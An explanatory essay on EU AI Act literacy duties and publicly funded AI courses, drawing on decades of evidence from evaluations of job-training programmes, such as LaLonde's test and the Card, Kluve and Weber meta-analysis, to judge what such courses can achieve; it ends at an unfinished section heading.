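# What evaluations of training programmes predict about AI literacy mandates and subsidised AI courses

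## What do AI literacy laws and subsidised courses ask for?

AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding a person needs to use artificial intelligence in an informed way and to know its risks. It became a legal term in 2024 with the European Union's AI Act, which requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to address the AI literacy of their staff. Other governments have mostly chosen to pay for courses or shape their content. The United Kingdom offers adults free online courses, Singapore gives its citizens credit to spend on training, and the United States publishes guidance on what a publicly funded course should contain.

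All of these policies are based on the expectation that trained people will get more out of AI and notice when it goes wrong. Existing research can help test this. Economists have evaluated publicly funded training for decades, often in studies that allocated places by lottery, and researchers have begun to run trials of AI training itself. What this evidence predicts depends on what the laws and courses require, which is rather little.

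### Knowing about AI and catching its mistakes

Article 3(56) of the AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guidance page for employers from Germany's federal network regulator, reprints the definition. The definition applies to "providers" (organisations that supply an AI system), "deployers" (organisations that use one in their work) and the people whom the system affects. For example, a software firm that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to sort its applicants is a deployer.

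This definition is broad enough that a person could meet much of it without ever catching an AI error. Oversight competence is narrower and harder to acquire. It is the ability, in one's own job, to notice when an AI system is wrong, judge when to rely on it, and step in effectively.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft its decision letters. A caseworker with AI literacy knows that such systems sometimes misstate the rules. A caseworker with oversight competence spots the one letter in ten that cites the wrong income limit, lets the other nine go out, and has the authority to hold back the wrong one. She must avoid both accepting wrong output (over-reliance) and rejecting correct output (under-reliance). A reviewer who distrusts every letter will catch every error but save the office no time. The caseworker also needs to know the income limit, which no general course on AI will teach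 her.

Between a course and any benefit to the public lie several steps, and it helps to keep them apart. For the caseworker they look like this:

1. Attendance: she takes the course and finishes it.
2. Knowledge: afterwards she can answer questions about how AI systems fail.
3. Skill on a test: given a batch of sample letters with mistakes planted in them, she finds more of the mistakes than she would have found without the course.
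4. Use at work: she checks real letters in the same way, with a queue waiting.
5. Persistence: she still does so a year later, when the office has moved to a newer system that makes different mistakes.
6. Fewer harms: fewer claimants lose money because of a wrong letter.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A caseworker may pass a quiz on AI errors and still miss one in a letter. She may do well on the sample letters but have only two minutes for each real one at work. Even if every caseworker checks well, claimants may keep losing money because the fault is in the income data that the office feeds into the system, which reading the letters won't reveal.

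The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the programme. A randomised trial randomly assigns people to a programme or a comparison group, and uses the comparison group's outcomes to estimate the counterfactual. An effect size, expressed in standard deviations (σ), is a programme's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome in the comparison group. For example, if untrained caseworkers find 10 of 20 planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and trained caseworkers find 12 on average, the effect size is 2/4, or 0.5σ.

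### How Article 4 changed

Article 4 of the AI Act sets out the duty on organisations. Parliament and the national governments added the article, which the Commission had not asked for, while they negotiated the law. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

The 2024 wording, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets beside the later proposal, required organisations that supply or use AI to adopt measures aimed at giving their staff, and others who operate AI systems for them, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to do this only "to their best extent". Lawyers distinguish an obligation of means, a duty to take measures, from an obligation of result, a duty to reach an outcome. The 2024 text combined the two. It required only measures, and "best extent" softened that duty further, but the measures had to aim at a level of literacy that somebody could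 in principle check.

Nobody had set the level of AI literacy required. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) point out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the Act gives little definition of AI literacy beyond the words "skills, knowledge, and understanding". A firm could train its staff in good faith and still not know whether a supervisory authority would find the result sufficient.

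On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty from firms, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Governments and the Commission would instead "encourage" firms to train people. In the preamble to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission argued that a general duty was ineffective because firms differ too much for one solution to suit them all. It also argued that the duty burdened smaller companies and that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not a firm faces penalties.

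There was little evidence for the first of these reasons. The duty had applied for nine months, and national authorities had not yet begun routine supervision of it. The Commission cited stakeholders' experience and data on the burden of compliance, but no measurements of anyone's literacy before or after the duty took effect. It did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

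Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that the Commission expected the change to Article 4 to save businesses €222.75 million a year, slightly more than half of the €429.5 million it hoped to save with all its amendments to the Act. The Commission assumed that some 222,750 enterprises use AI and that the duty costs each of them €1,000 a year on top of the training they would have given anyway. For a firm of fifty people, that is €20 a head. This rough estimate gives an idea of how much extra training the Commission thought the law was producing.

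Telecommunications companies welcomed the Commission's proposed change. The EU's data protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC opposed it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors asked legislators to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text. None of the Council's changes that Niestadt lists concerns literacy. Five days later, two committees of the Parliament voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a report under which firms themselves would still have a duty to support the improvement of their staff's AI literacy.

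The committees got most of what they wanted in the amended law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Firms must now act "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, with measures that suit what those staff already know, the context in which they use the AI system, and the people on whom they use it. The legislators also ruled out the old reading by adding that the obligation "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual.

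| Version of Article 4 | Who carries the duty | What they must do | Level of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 text, applied from 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure literacy, as far as they can | "Sufficient" |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and national governments | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures | "Sufficient", as an aim of the encouragement |
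| Text in force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and national governments | Take measures to support the development of literacy | None guaranteed for any individual |

The legislators dropped the Commission's claim that a general duty is ineffective. They wrote that "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" would not suit every type of firm, and repeated the Commission's point about burdens on small companies. Employers must still act, but Article 4 no longer sets a standard they must reach and is now close to a pure obligation of means. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) therefore advises its clients to document their training and awareness programmes, and says they need not certify that any individual is competent.

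Two further paragraphs place duties on public bodies. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission and the national governments to help firms meet the duty, particularly small and medium-sized ones. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply on the Act's official information website. Paragraph 3 requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Neither paragraph sets a deadline. The legislators suggested drawing on the EU's existing Digital Competence Framework for Citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools.

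The common objectives may be the most important part of the new article. If the Board writes them as topics for a course to cover, a slide deck would be enough to meet them. It could instead write them as things that staff should be able to do, such as finding errors in the output of the system they use. The Board's recommendations will not bind firms, but cautious firms tend to follow such documents closely.

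### What a supervisor can check

Most of the AI Act, including its provisions for national supervision, became applicable on 2 August 2026. By then the softer Article 4 had been in force for six days. The 2024 wording lapsed before routine supervision began, so nobody can know how authorities would have judged a "sufficient level" of AI literacy or whether firms would have trained people differently under the threat of supervision.

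Member states set most of the penalties for infringing the Act. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union allows them to use fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, and requires them to take account of the interests of small firms. The Commission's AI Office supervises a smaller group, chiefly companies that offer AI systems built on their own general-purpose models. It can fine those companies for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act, which appears to include Article 4.

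The Bundesnetzagentur gives the most concrete guidance available from a regulator on what it expects. Much of its page lists what firms do not need: a particular course format, an external certificate, an AI officer or a set number of hours. The authority will not inspect firms' measures in advance. Firms decide for themselves which measures to take, because needs vary with the system, the task and what staff already know, but their decisions should be plausible.

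The Bundesnetzagentur suggests that firms work in three phases. They first find out who uses which AI systems, for what purpose and at what risk, then design suitable measures, and finally document, evaluate and update them. The records should cover each measure's type, content and duration, and the names or groups of those who took part. These records protect a firm if something goes wrong, since a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially where harm results. Under the old wording, the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* had similarly urged companies to log their training sessions and workshops.

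Records of this kind document attendance, one of the steps from course to outcome. They can show that forty people sat through a two-hour session on a certain date and what the slides covered. Evaluation could go beyond attendance, because the Bundesnetzagentur also recommends that firms regularly assess whether they have met their objectives, and a firm could choose an objective such as "reviewers catch four in five planted errors". But the firm picks the objective, and the regulator's suggested training content does little to encourage an objective like that. The content starts with the basics of data and AI, including terms and history, then covers the technology and the legal classification of the systems in use, and ends with role-specific training on technical, legal or ethical aspects. It doesn't include practice in finding mistakes, though the regulator stresses that the list is neither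 binding nor complete.

To fill gaps in the law, interface, the think tank that published the framework by Velasco and colleagues, has made a non-binding proposal that firms sort people into three tiers. The tiers depend on how much people interact with AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of job title or technical background. Each tier has its own literacy objective and form of measurement. People in the lowest tier need only a general awareness of what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what can go wrong. This seems a sensible way to spend a limited training budget, since a caseworker who signs off AI-drafted letters needs much more training than a colleague who uses a chatbot to tidy up minutes.

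### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

The Act requires much more for a limited class of AI systems, which it calls high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive uses, including some in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. Two articles cover the people in charge of these systems.

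Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard that output, and intervene or stop the system. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Together, these abilities come close to a definition of oversight competence, though Article 14 does not use that term.

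Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). An employer who runs a reasonable course meets Article 4 even if nobody learns anything, but does not meet Article 26(2) if it then puts an incapable person in charge of a hiring system. Authority and support also affect whether people can use at work the skills they show on a test. A recruiter who sees that the system has ranked a candidate wrongly can do little about it if her manager judges her by how often she follows the ranking.

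The article at least addresses whether a person can do the job, but it too has gaps. The legislators did not define how much competence is "necessary", just as they did not define a "sufficient" level of literacy in 2024, and they prescribed no test. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when implementing oversight.

The Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26(2), because technical standards and national authorities were late. The rules for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use must comply by 2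 August 2030 in any case. For now, the Act's only general duty concerning the competence of an ordinary employer's staff is the one in Article 4, which does not guarantee that staff will be competent.

### Courses that governments pay for

The state pays some or all of the cost of subsidised courses, and people or firms decide whether to take part. Separate research examines how much training the subsidies add beyond what participants would have taken anyway. The schemes differ greatly in how much training they offer.

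In June 2025 the British government and a group of technology companies undertook to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In January 2026 ministers raised the goal to 10 million, close to a third of the workforce, and opened a set of free online courses to all adults. Some of the courses last about twenty minutes. They concentrate on everyday uses such as drafting text and handling administrative tasks, and people who finish earn a digital badge. The 10 million goal is for attendance, the first of the six steps.

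Singapore's SkillsFuture, a national adult education programme that began in 2015, gives citizens aged 25 and over a S$500 credit for approved courses, on top of direct subsidies that cover much of the fee. In May 2024 the government added S$4,000 for every citizen aged 40 or over, to spend on a narrower range of courses meant to improve job prospects. AI courses are among the many that learners can choose. In its February 2026 budget, the government added six months of free access to premium AI tools for people who take selected AI courses. The S$4,000 credit can pay for months of part-time study, which makes SkillsFuture much more like the job training that economists have evaluated than a course lasting an hour or less is.

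The US federal government has so far concentrated on the content of training. In February 2026 the Department of Labor published an AI literacy framework for the state and local agencies that run publicly funded job training. The framework is voluntary, has no budget of its own, and sets no hours or enrolment target. It encourages agencies to use federal training money they already receive. It has five content areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate what it produces, and how to use it responsibly. The fourth is closer to oversight competence than anything on the German regulator's list of topics. The department also advises agencies to teach through hands-on practice and in the context of particular jobs, but whoever runs a course decides whether to follow that advice.

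Public AI training in the EU is fragmented. The Commission presents Article 4 and its own training and recruitment measures as parts of one effort, for example in data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. Article 4's new paragraph 2 obliges the Commission and the member states to help firms. In Germany, that help includes a publicly supported network of about 100 AI instructors who give small and medium-sized firms free workshops, demonstrations and individual advice, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that advise small firms and public bodies on technology, also offer training.

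The best-known European course, *Elements of AI*, is older than the law. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 as a free online introduction that takes roughly thirty hours. When Finland held the presidency of the Council in late 2019, its government offered to have the course translated into all the EU's official languages, aiming to reach 1 per cent of EU citizens. The course is about ninety times as long as the shortest British lessons, but both would count as measures under Article 4, and an employer could enter either in its records.

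## Why do completion rates not show that training works?

Organisations that run courses usually report how many people enrolled, how many finished and how much they liked the courses. The British goal of training 10 million workers is a count of this kind. These numbers are easy to collect, but they could be the same even if the courses taught nobody anything.

Counting the people on subsidised courses doesn't even show that the subsidy produced any extra training, because private employers might have trained the same people without it. Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, calls this the problem of "existence".

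Some organisers also test people before and after the course. That is better, but average scores can rise just because people with lower scores drop out. Suppose 100 people start a course with an average score of 70. The 60 who finish began with an average of 74, and the 40 who dropped out began with 64. If the organiser compares everyone's starting average with the final average of those who finished, they will report a gain of 4 points even if no one learned anything.

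### Three answers from one set of scores

Suppose a firm avoids this mistake. Volunteers for an AI course score 70 before the course and 78 after it on a test of spotting errors in AI output. Colleagues who did not enrol take the same tests at the same times and score 60 and 66. To work out what the course added, the firm needs to know what the volunteers would have scored without it. Nobody can observe that score, so each of the usual calculations uses a guess instead.

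| Calculation | Guess at the volunteers' final score without the course | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers against colleagues after the course | 66, the colleagues' final score | 78 − 66 = 12 points |
| Volunteers before and after | 70, their own starting score | 78 − 70 = 8 points |
| Volunteers' gain minus colleagues' gain | 76, their starting score plus the colleagues' gain of 6 | 78 − 76 = 2 points |

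A firm that tested people only at the end of the course would credit it with the volunteers' full 12-point lead over their colleagues, but the volunteers were 10 points ahead before it began. This is selection bias, the error that arises when people who take a course differ beforehand from people who don't.

The course added 8 points only if the volunteers' scores would have stayed the same without it. Their colleagues gained 6 points without the course, perhaps because they had seen the test before or were using AI at work every day.

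Economists call the third calculation difference-in-differences. It allows for the volunteers' head start and for anything that raised everybody's score by the same amount. The 2-point estimate is right if both groups would have improved equally without the course. But people who sign up for an AI course may be the ones who experiment with AI in the evenings. If they would have gained 8 points anyway, the course did nothing. If they would have gained only 3, because they could already find the easy errors, the course added 5. Volunteers may also pass on what they learn to their colleagues, in which case the course caused some of the colleagues' 6-point gain. The four averages are not enough to tell which of these happened.

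### The dip before enrolment

Economists learned this from job training. In 1972 the US Department of Labor offered Ashenfelter the job of directing its Office of Evaluation. One of the office's main questions was whether a large federal training programme raised participants' incomes. The Department linked its trainee records to quarterly earnings in Social Security files, so evaluators could follow each person's earnings in the years before and after training. They compared the trainees with a random sample of workers.

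The trainees earned less than the comparison sample both before and after the programme. A direct comparison would have made the training look harmful, so the evaluators compared the growth in the two groups' earnings. Ashenfelter describes this as the origin of difference-in-differences, and says that much of its appeal to a Washington official was that it needed no elaborate explanation.

Evaluators then noticed that trainees' earnings tended to fall sharply just before they entered the programme, a pattern now known as Ashenfelter's dip. A welder who normally earns $10,000 a year might lose his job, earn $6,000 that year, enrol on a course, and be back at $10,000 the year after. Even if the course was useless, a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of $4,000, and subtracting the earnings growth of people with steady jobs would remove very little of it. Starting the comparison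 one year earlier would make the gain disappear. Ashenfelter's own results also varied a great deal with the period he counted as "before". He concluded that only random assignment offered a transparent and credible solution, and argued for it at a conference in 1974, when the idea was very controversial.

Something similar could easily happen with AI courses. Just after an employee lets an invented citation into a report, her manager may send her on a course. She would probably check citations more carefully for the next few months even without it.

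Later work suggested that a fall in earnings before training is only part of the problem. In *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, Heckman and Smith (1999) used a large job-training experiment to see what participants would have earned without training, and found that neither before-and-after comparisons nor difference-in-differences gave credible estimates. Changes in labour force status (roughly, whether people were working, looking for work or doing neither) drove enrolment more than changes in earnings did, and people often seemed to use training as a way to look for work. An evaluator who matched trainees on earnings alone to people who didn't enrol would miss this. Smith (2000) concluded that the assumptions behind difference-in-differences were "a very poor approximation to reality" for job training.

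### LaLonde's test

The most influential evidence came from *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986). LaLonde took a programme whose effect was known from a randomised trial, discarded the trial's control group, and tested whether standard econometric methods could recover that effect.

The programme was the National Supported Work Demonstration of the mid-1970s. It guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months, in small crews with a counsellor, to people with very poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned qualified applicants either to the programme or to a control group that got no help from it.

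The trial shows that trainees' progress can be a misleading measure of a programme's effect. Women in the programme earned an average of $895 in 1975 and $4,670 in 1979, in 1982 dollars. An organiser reporting gains since the start would have claimed $3,775. Women in the control group went from $877 to $3,819 without the programme, so more than three quarters of the trainees' gain would have come anyway. The programme's effect was the $851 difference between the two groups' annual earnings in 1979. For men it was $886, but the sample was small and the estimate quite uncertain.

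LaLonde then compared the same trainees with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), which was matched to Social Security earnings. An evaluator without a trial would have had to make this kind of comparison.

| Estimate of the effect on yearly earnings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | $851 | $886 |
| Earnings after training, against PSID | −$3,357 | −$15,578 |
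| Earnings after training, against CPS | −$3,363 | −$8,870 |
| Difference-in-differences, against PSID | $3,097 | $425 |
| Difference-in-differences, against CPS | $3,578 | $1,714 |
| Adjusting for all recorded characteristics, against PSID | $2,097 | −$1,228 |
| Adjusting for all recorded characteristics, against CPS | $1,041 | −$805 |

The simple comparisons are badly misleading because the men in the surveys had been earning several times as much as the trainees before the programme began. Difference-in-differences overstated the effect on women roughly fourfold, as one would expect if they enrolled when their earnings were unusually low. Adjusting for everything the surveys recorded came closer to the true effect, but those estimates would have led an official to conclude that the programme helped women and harmed men.

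Evaluators at the time sensibly discarded any method that found a difference between the groups before the training started. LaLonde found that this helped but was not enough. Women in the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in early 1976 closely resembled the trainees and had nearly the same earnings in 1975, so the comparison passed the check. The estimated effect was still about $2,100 too high, possibly because the women in the trial had all applied for the programme and the women in the survey had not.

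Methods that also modelled the decision to enrol usually came closer to the trial's result. But their lowest and highest estimates still differed by $1,308 for women and $1,546 for men, and evaluators had little basis for choosing among them. LaLonde warned policymakers that existing evaluations of training programmes "may contain large and unknown biases".

### Can better statistics replace the lottery?

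In the late 1990s, Dehejia and Wahba argued in *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* that evaluators could estimate a programme's effect without a trial. They matched each trainee with outsiders who had a similar propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would be in the programme. This avoids comparing a dropout with no recent job to a well-paid married man of forty. Their estimates came close to the trial's for the men in LaLonde's data with two years of earlier earnings on record.

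Smith and Todd (2003) reanalysed the same data in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* and found that the results were highly sensitive to which characteristics went into the score and which trainees were in the sample. They thought matching was useful, but not a general solution.

Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that evaluators must build a new score for each pair of groups they compare. With a suitable score, matching reproduced the trial's result in every sample. For LaLonde's original men it gave $880 and $863, against the trial's $886. But when Dehejia used scores built for the other samples, the estimates for these men fell to between −$1,419 and $247. Dehejia said that a careful researcher without a trial would not have trusted matching for this group. For the men with two years of earlier earnings, the same exercise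 gave a narrower range of estimates, from $1,283 to $1,991. Dehejia therefore claims only that matching can work if evaluators have at least two years of earlier earnings, and that they can often tell when it is failing.

The debate has not really ended, but the two sides now disagree about less. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reran LaLonde's exercise with ten methods, several using machine learning. Once they dropped people who had no counterpart in the other group, the methods largely agreed. The estimates centred on the trial's result when the comparison group came from one survey, but were all negative when it came from the other, although the trial's estimate was positive.

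Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it had started. The estimate should have been zero, but every method produced a large negative number. Modern methods are thus good at comparing trainees with outsiders who look the same on paper, but they cannot guarantee that the two groups would have earned the same without the programme. Imbens and Xu also describe a study of lottery players, with six years of earnings data from before the win, in which placebo tests showed no sign of bias.

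An employer is unlikely to have comparable data for an AI course. It may know its employees' salaries for the past six years, but it will have no record of how many AI errors they caught each year.

A Microsoft study comes closer to the case of people who sign up for an AI course. In December 2022 the company switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users had been free to switch it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, found that the people who opted in used their computers more, and more intensively, than those who did not. Careful adjustment for recorded characteristics removed all of the resulting bias for one measure of how the computers performed. For the measure that the feature was meant to change, even the best method estimated a fall of 54 per cent, when the true fall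 was 43 per cent. The recorded characteristics explained almost nothing about that measure, so adjusting for them could not help much.

That estimate had also passed a common check for hidden bias, which tests whether some unrecorded difference could plausibly have produced the whole effect. The effect was too large for that. The check is reassuring about whether a course helps at all, but much less so for a government deciding whether the course is worth its cost, because an unrecorded difference could still have produced part of the effect.

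Evaluators also have some freedom to influence the result. According to IZA World of Labor, an online reference work on labour economics, choices that lead to quite different estimates can look equally plausible even to expert readers. Trials leave evaluators less freedom, which matters when the organisation selling a course also evaluates it.

### Agreement on average, and the choice of outcome

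Defenders of studies without random assignment have good evidence on their side. *Active Labor Market Policy Evaluations* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2010) collected 199 estimates from 97 studies, conducted between 1995 and 2007, of public employment programmes. Studies that used random assignment were neither more nor less likely than the others to find a positive or a statistically significant effect. If selection bias still pushed most evaluations in one direction, the two groups' results should have differed.

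This is reassuring about the literature as a whole, and it is why averages from many studies deserve attention. It is weaker evidence about any single study. In LaLonde's data the estimates were mostly too high for women and too low for men, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Sign and significance are also crude measures of agreement, since a study that estimates twice the true effect still counts as agreeing with the trial. Someone deciding whether to renew one AI course has only one estimate, so they cannot rely on errors cancelling out.

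Card and colleagues found that studies measuring whether people were still registered as unemployed were more likely to report success than studies measuring employment or earnings. A person can leave the register without finding a job, for instance by giving up the search. The date of measurement can matter just as much as the choice of outcome. In 1977 women in the Supported Work programme earned $4,625 more than the control group, largely because the programme was paying their wages. By 1979 the gap had shrunk to $851.

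Evaluators of AI courses may be tempted to use the same weak measures. A quiz written by the course's own teachers and taken on the last afternoon will probably make the course look more effective than a check of real work six months later. A course that teaches people to distrust everything will score well on a test that counts only the errors they catch.

### Being offered a course and taking it

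An employer or a government can usually randomise only the offer of a course, not attendance. Suppose a firm offers AI training to 200 of its 400 employees, chosen at random, and 100 of them attend. If the 200 later score 2 points higher on average than the other 200, those 2 points are the effect of the offer.

If the offer did nothing for the 100 people who stayed away, the whole difference must come from the 100 who attended, and they gained 4 points each on average. If 20 of the employees without an offer had meanwhile found a similar course elsewhere, the offer would have raised attendance from 10 to 50 per cent. The general rule is to divide the effect of the offer by the difference in attendance:

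effect of attending = effect of the offer ÷ (share attending with an offer − share attending without one)

Here that is 2 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or 5 points. The rule holds if the offer affects scores only through attendance and doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have attended. The result applies to people who attended because of the offer. It may not hold for those who ignored the offer, who would have to attend if the firm made the training compulsory.

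Skipping the division and comparing the 100 who attended with the 100 who didn't brings back selection bias. Although the firm held a lottery, the employees themselves decided whether to attend.

An employee deciding whether to give up an afternoon needs to know the effect of attending a course, while a government deciding whether to fund a scheme needs to know the effect of offering it. Completion rates help with the government's question. If a course adds 4 points for those who finish and does nothing for anyone else, and only one in twenty people offered it finish, the offer adds 0.2 points on average. Low completion can therefore show that a scheme achieves little, but high completion cannot show that it achieves much, because the people who finish may gain little from the course.

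Real trials have this problem in both groups. GAO (1996), the audit office of the US Congress, followed up a trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s. Some people assigned to training never enrolled or did not complete it, and many in the control group got training elsewhere. If the training worked, both would have shrunk the measured difference between the groups. GAO found some positive effects in the first years, but no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years. That result is a fair guide to what the programme added to the help people could already find, but a weaker guide to what training does for someone who would otherwise get none.

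## What does publicly funded training achieve on average, and when?

The five-year follow-up of the Job Training Partnership Act trial evaluated one programme, and evaluations of other programmes reached quite different results. Economists estimate the typical effect by pooling many studies in a meta-analysis. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) is the best-known meta-analysis of public employment programmes, and it includes more than twice as many studies as the 97 in their 2010 paper.

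Evaluations have found that, on average, publicly funded training does little for employment in the first year after it ends and noticeably more later on. This suggests that training works slowly, but the evidence that gains keep growing is weaker than the averages make it look. Poor early results from AI courses may therefore still be a cause for concern.

### How 207 studies became 857 estimates

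Active labour market programmes are public training, job-search help, job subsidies or sanctions meant to move people into work. Card and colleagues found their first 97 studies by surveying two networks of economists in 2007. In 2014 they searched researchers' home pages, working-paper databases and everything that cited the earlier reviews, and kept 110 of the 154 additional studies they found. A study qualified if it used data on individuals and either compared participants with people outside the programme or corrected statistically for selection.

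A study that reports results separately for men and women one, two and three years after a course yields six estimates. The 207 studies yield 857 estimates, covering 526 combinations of a programme and a group of participants. About half of the estimates concern classroom or on-the-job training. Germany accounts for 253 and the United States for 57. Roughly a fifth come from randomised trials.

The three economists did the coding themselves because they had found that even advanced graduate students often misread the studies. They first classified every estimate as significantly positive, significantly negative, or not clearly different from zero. For 352 estimates from 83 studies, they could also calculate how much the programme changed the share of participants with a job.

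### How large the average effect is

Across those 352 estimates, the average effect on employment was 0.04σ within about a year of the programme's end, 0.12σ after one to two years, and 0.19σ after that. The first effect is not clearly different from zero.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, the standard deviation σ is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people with a job. When half the comparison group has a job, σ is 0.5 and the three effects come to about 2, 6 and 9.5 percentage points. The 6-point effect means that if 50 out of 100 people would have been in work anyway, about 56 are in work one to two years after the programme. When 80 per cent of the comparison group has a job, σ is 0.4 and the effects shrink to about 1.6, 4.8 and 7.6 points.

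In a 2017 revision, Card and colleagues reported the averages as 1.6, 5.4 and 8.7 percentage points. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to be employed than those who stopped at high school. But a few very successful programmes pull the averages up, and the median effects were only 1.0, 3.0 and 4.9 points.

The estimates vary widely, even among the most precise studies, so chance explains only part of the spread. Of the estimates for the first year, 40 per cent were significantly positive and 18 per cent significantly negative. After more than two years, the shares were 61 and 4 per cent. An official who knows only that a programme provides training can therefore expect a modest gain, but could plausibly find no effect.

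### Why training looks worse at first

The average hides large differences between types of programme. This table shows the mean effects on employment, in percentage points:

| Type of programme | Up to one year after | One to two years after | More than two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Job-search help | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Subsidised jobs with private employers | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
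| Other programmes, mostly combinations | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| All programmes | 1.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

The last row also includes subsidised jobs in the public sector, which had small or negative effects throughout.

Someone who spends six months training as a welder usually stops applying for jobs, and in some countries the employment office excuses her from having to. Meanwhile, people in the comparison group keep looking and some find work, so they are ahead of her when she finishes the course. Economists call this the lock-in effect. If employers value what she has learned, she catches up and then overtakes them.

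Job-search help has a small effect that stays about the same over time, because it pushes people to apply sooner but teaches them little that would raise their chances of finding work years later.

It is harder to say anything about sanctions, such as benefit cuts for people who do not look for work. In the 2015 version, Card and colleagues reported large short-term effects for 116 estimates labelled as sanctions or threats. The revision lists the same number of estimates, with the same results, under "other" programmes, most of which combine job-search help with training or subsidised work. It includes only eight estimates for monitoring and sanctions, and seven for the threat of being sent on a programme.

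### How much of the growth is real

The average employment effect that Card and colleagues report rises from 1.6 percentage points in the first year to 8.7 after two years, but the two averages cover different sets of programmes. The first is based on 141 estimates and the second on only 68. Sixteen of those 68 are for subsidised jobs with private employers, which had an average effect of 21.1 points. Without these sixteen, the long-run average would be about 5 points.

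A fairer test is to follow the same programmes over time. For programmes with estimates at both dates, the effect grew by an average of 2.1 points between the first year and the second, then stayed about the same. Training programmes accounted for this growth. Their effect rose by 3.2 points between the first and second years and did not grow after that. Training therefore does start slowly, but the catching up seems to end within about two years of the course.

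The randomised trials also give reason to doubt that the effects grow over time. Their average effects on employment fell over the three periods, from 4.4 to 2.5 to 0.5 percentage points, while those in the other studies rose from 0.9 to 6.0 to 11.0. This is partly because many of the trials tested job-search help and many of the other studies evaluated training. After allowing for such differences, Card and colleagues found almost no gap between trials and other studies in the overall size of the effects, as they had in 2010. That comparison does not show whether effects grow over time in trials as they do elsewhere, and the trials provided only 15 long-run employment estimates.

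Selection bias alone could make the estimated effect of a course grow over time. If people who choose training are more ambitious than those who do not, the lock-in effect would hide their advantage while they were in class, and that advantage would later look like a growing effect of the course. Following the same programme over time does not solve this problem, because the same ambitious people are in the data at each date.

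### Who gains, and whether longer courses do more

The long-term unemployed gained about 8 points more from programmes than ordinary recipients of unemployment insurance. Training helped them particularly, whereas poorer participants with a weak attachment to work seemed to gain more from job-search help. Programmes for women had effects about 5 points larger than programmes for both sexes. Compared with programmes for mixed ages, effects were about 7 points smaller in programmes for older workers and about 3 points smaller in those for people under 25, although the difference for under-25s could be due to chance.

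Programmes also appeared to work better when the economy was weak. In Denmark, France, Germany and the United States, their effects were about 10 points larger when economic growth was 3 points lower. This evidence comes mainly from German programmes of the early 2000s. The weak economy may not be the cause, because different people lose their jobs in a recession and governments may offer them different courses.

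Card and colleagues found that programmes lasting more than nine months did 2 to 3 points worse than shorter ones, but the difference could be chance. The extra hours may still help, because governments may send people with poorer prospects on longer courses. The comparison can't show how well very short courses work, such as a twenty-minute British online lesson, because it only divided programmes into those above and below nine months.

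### What the large American trials found

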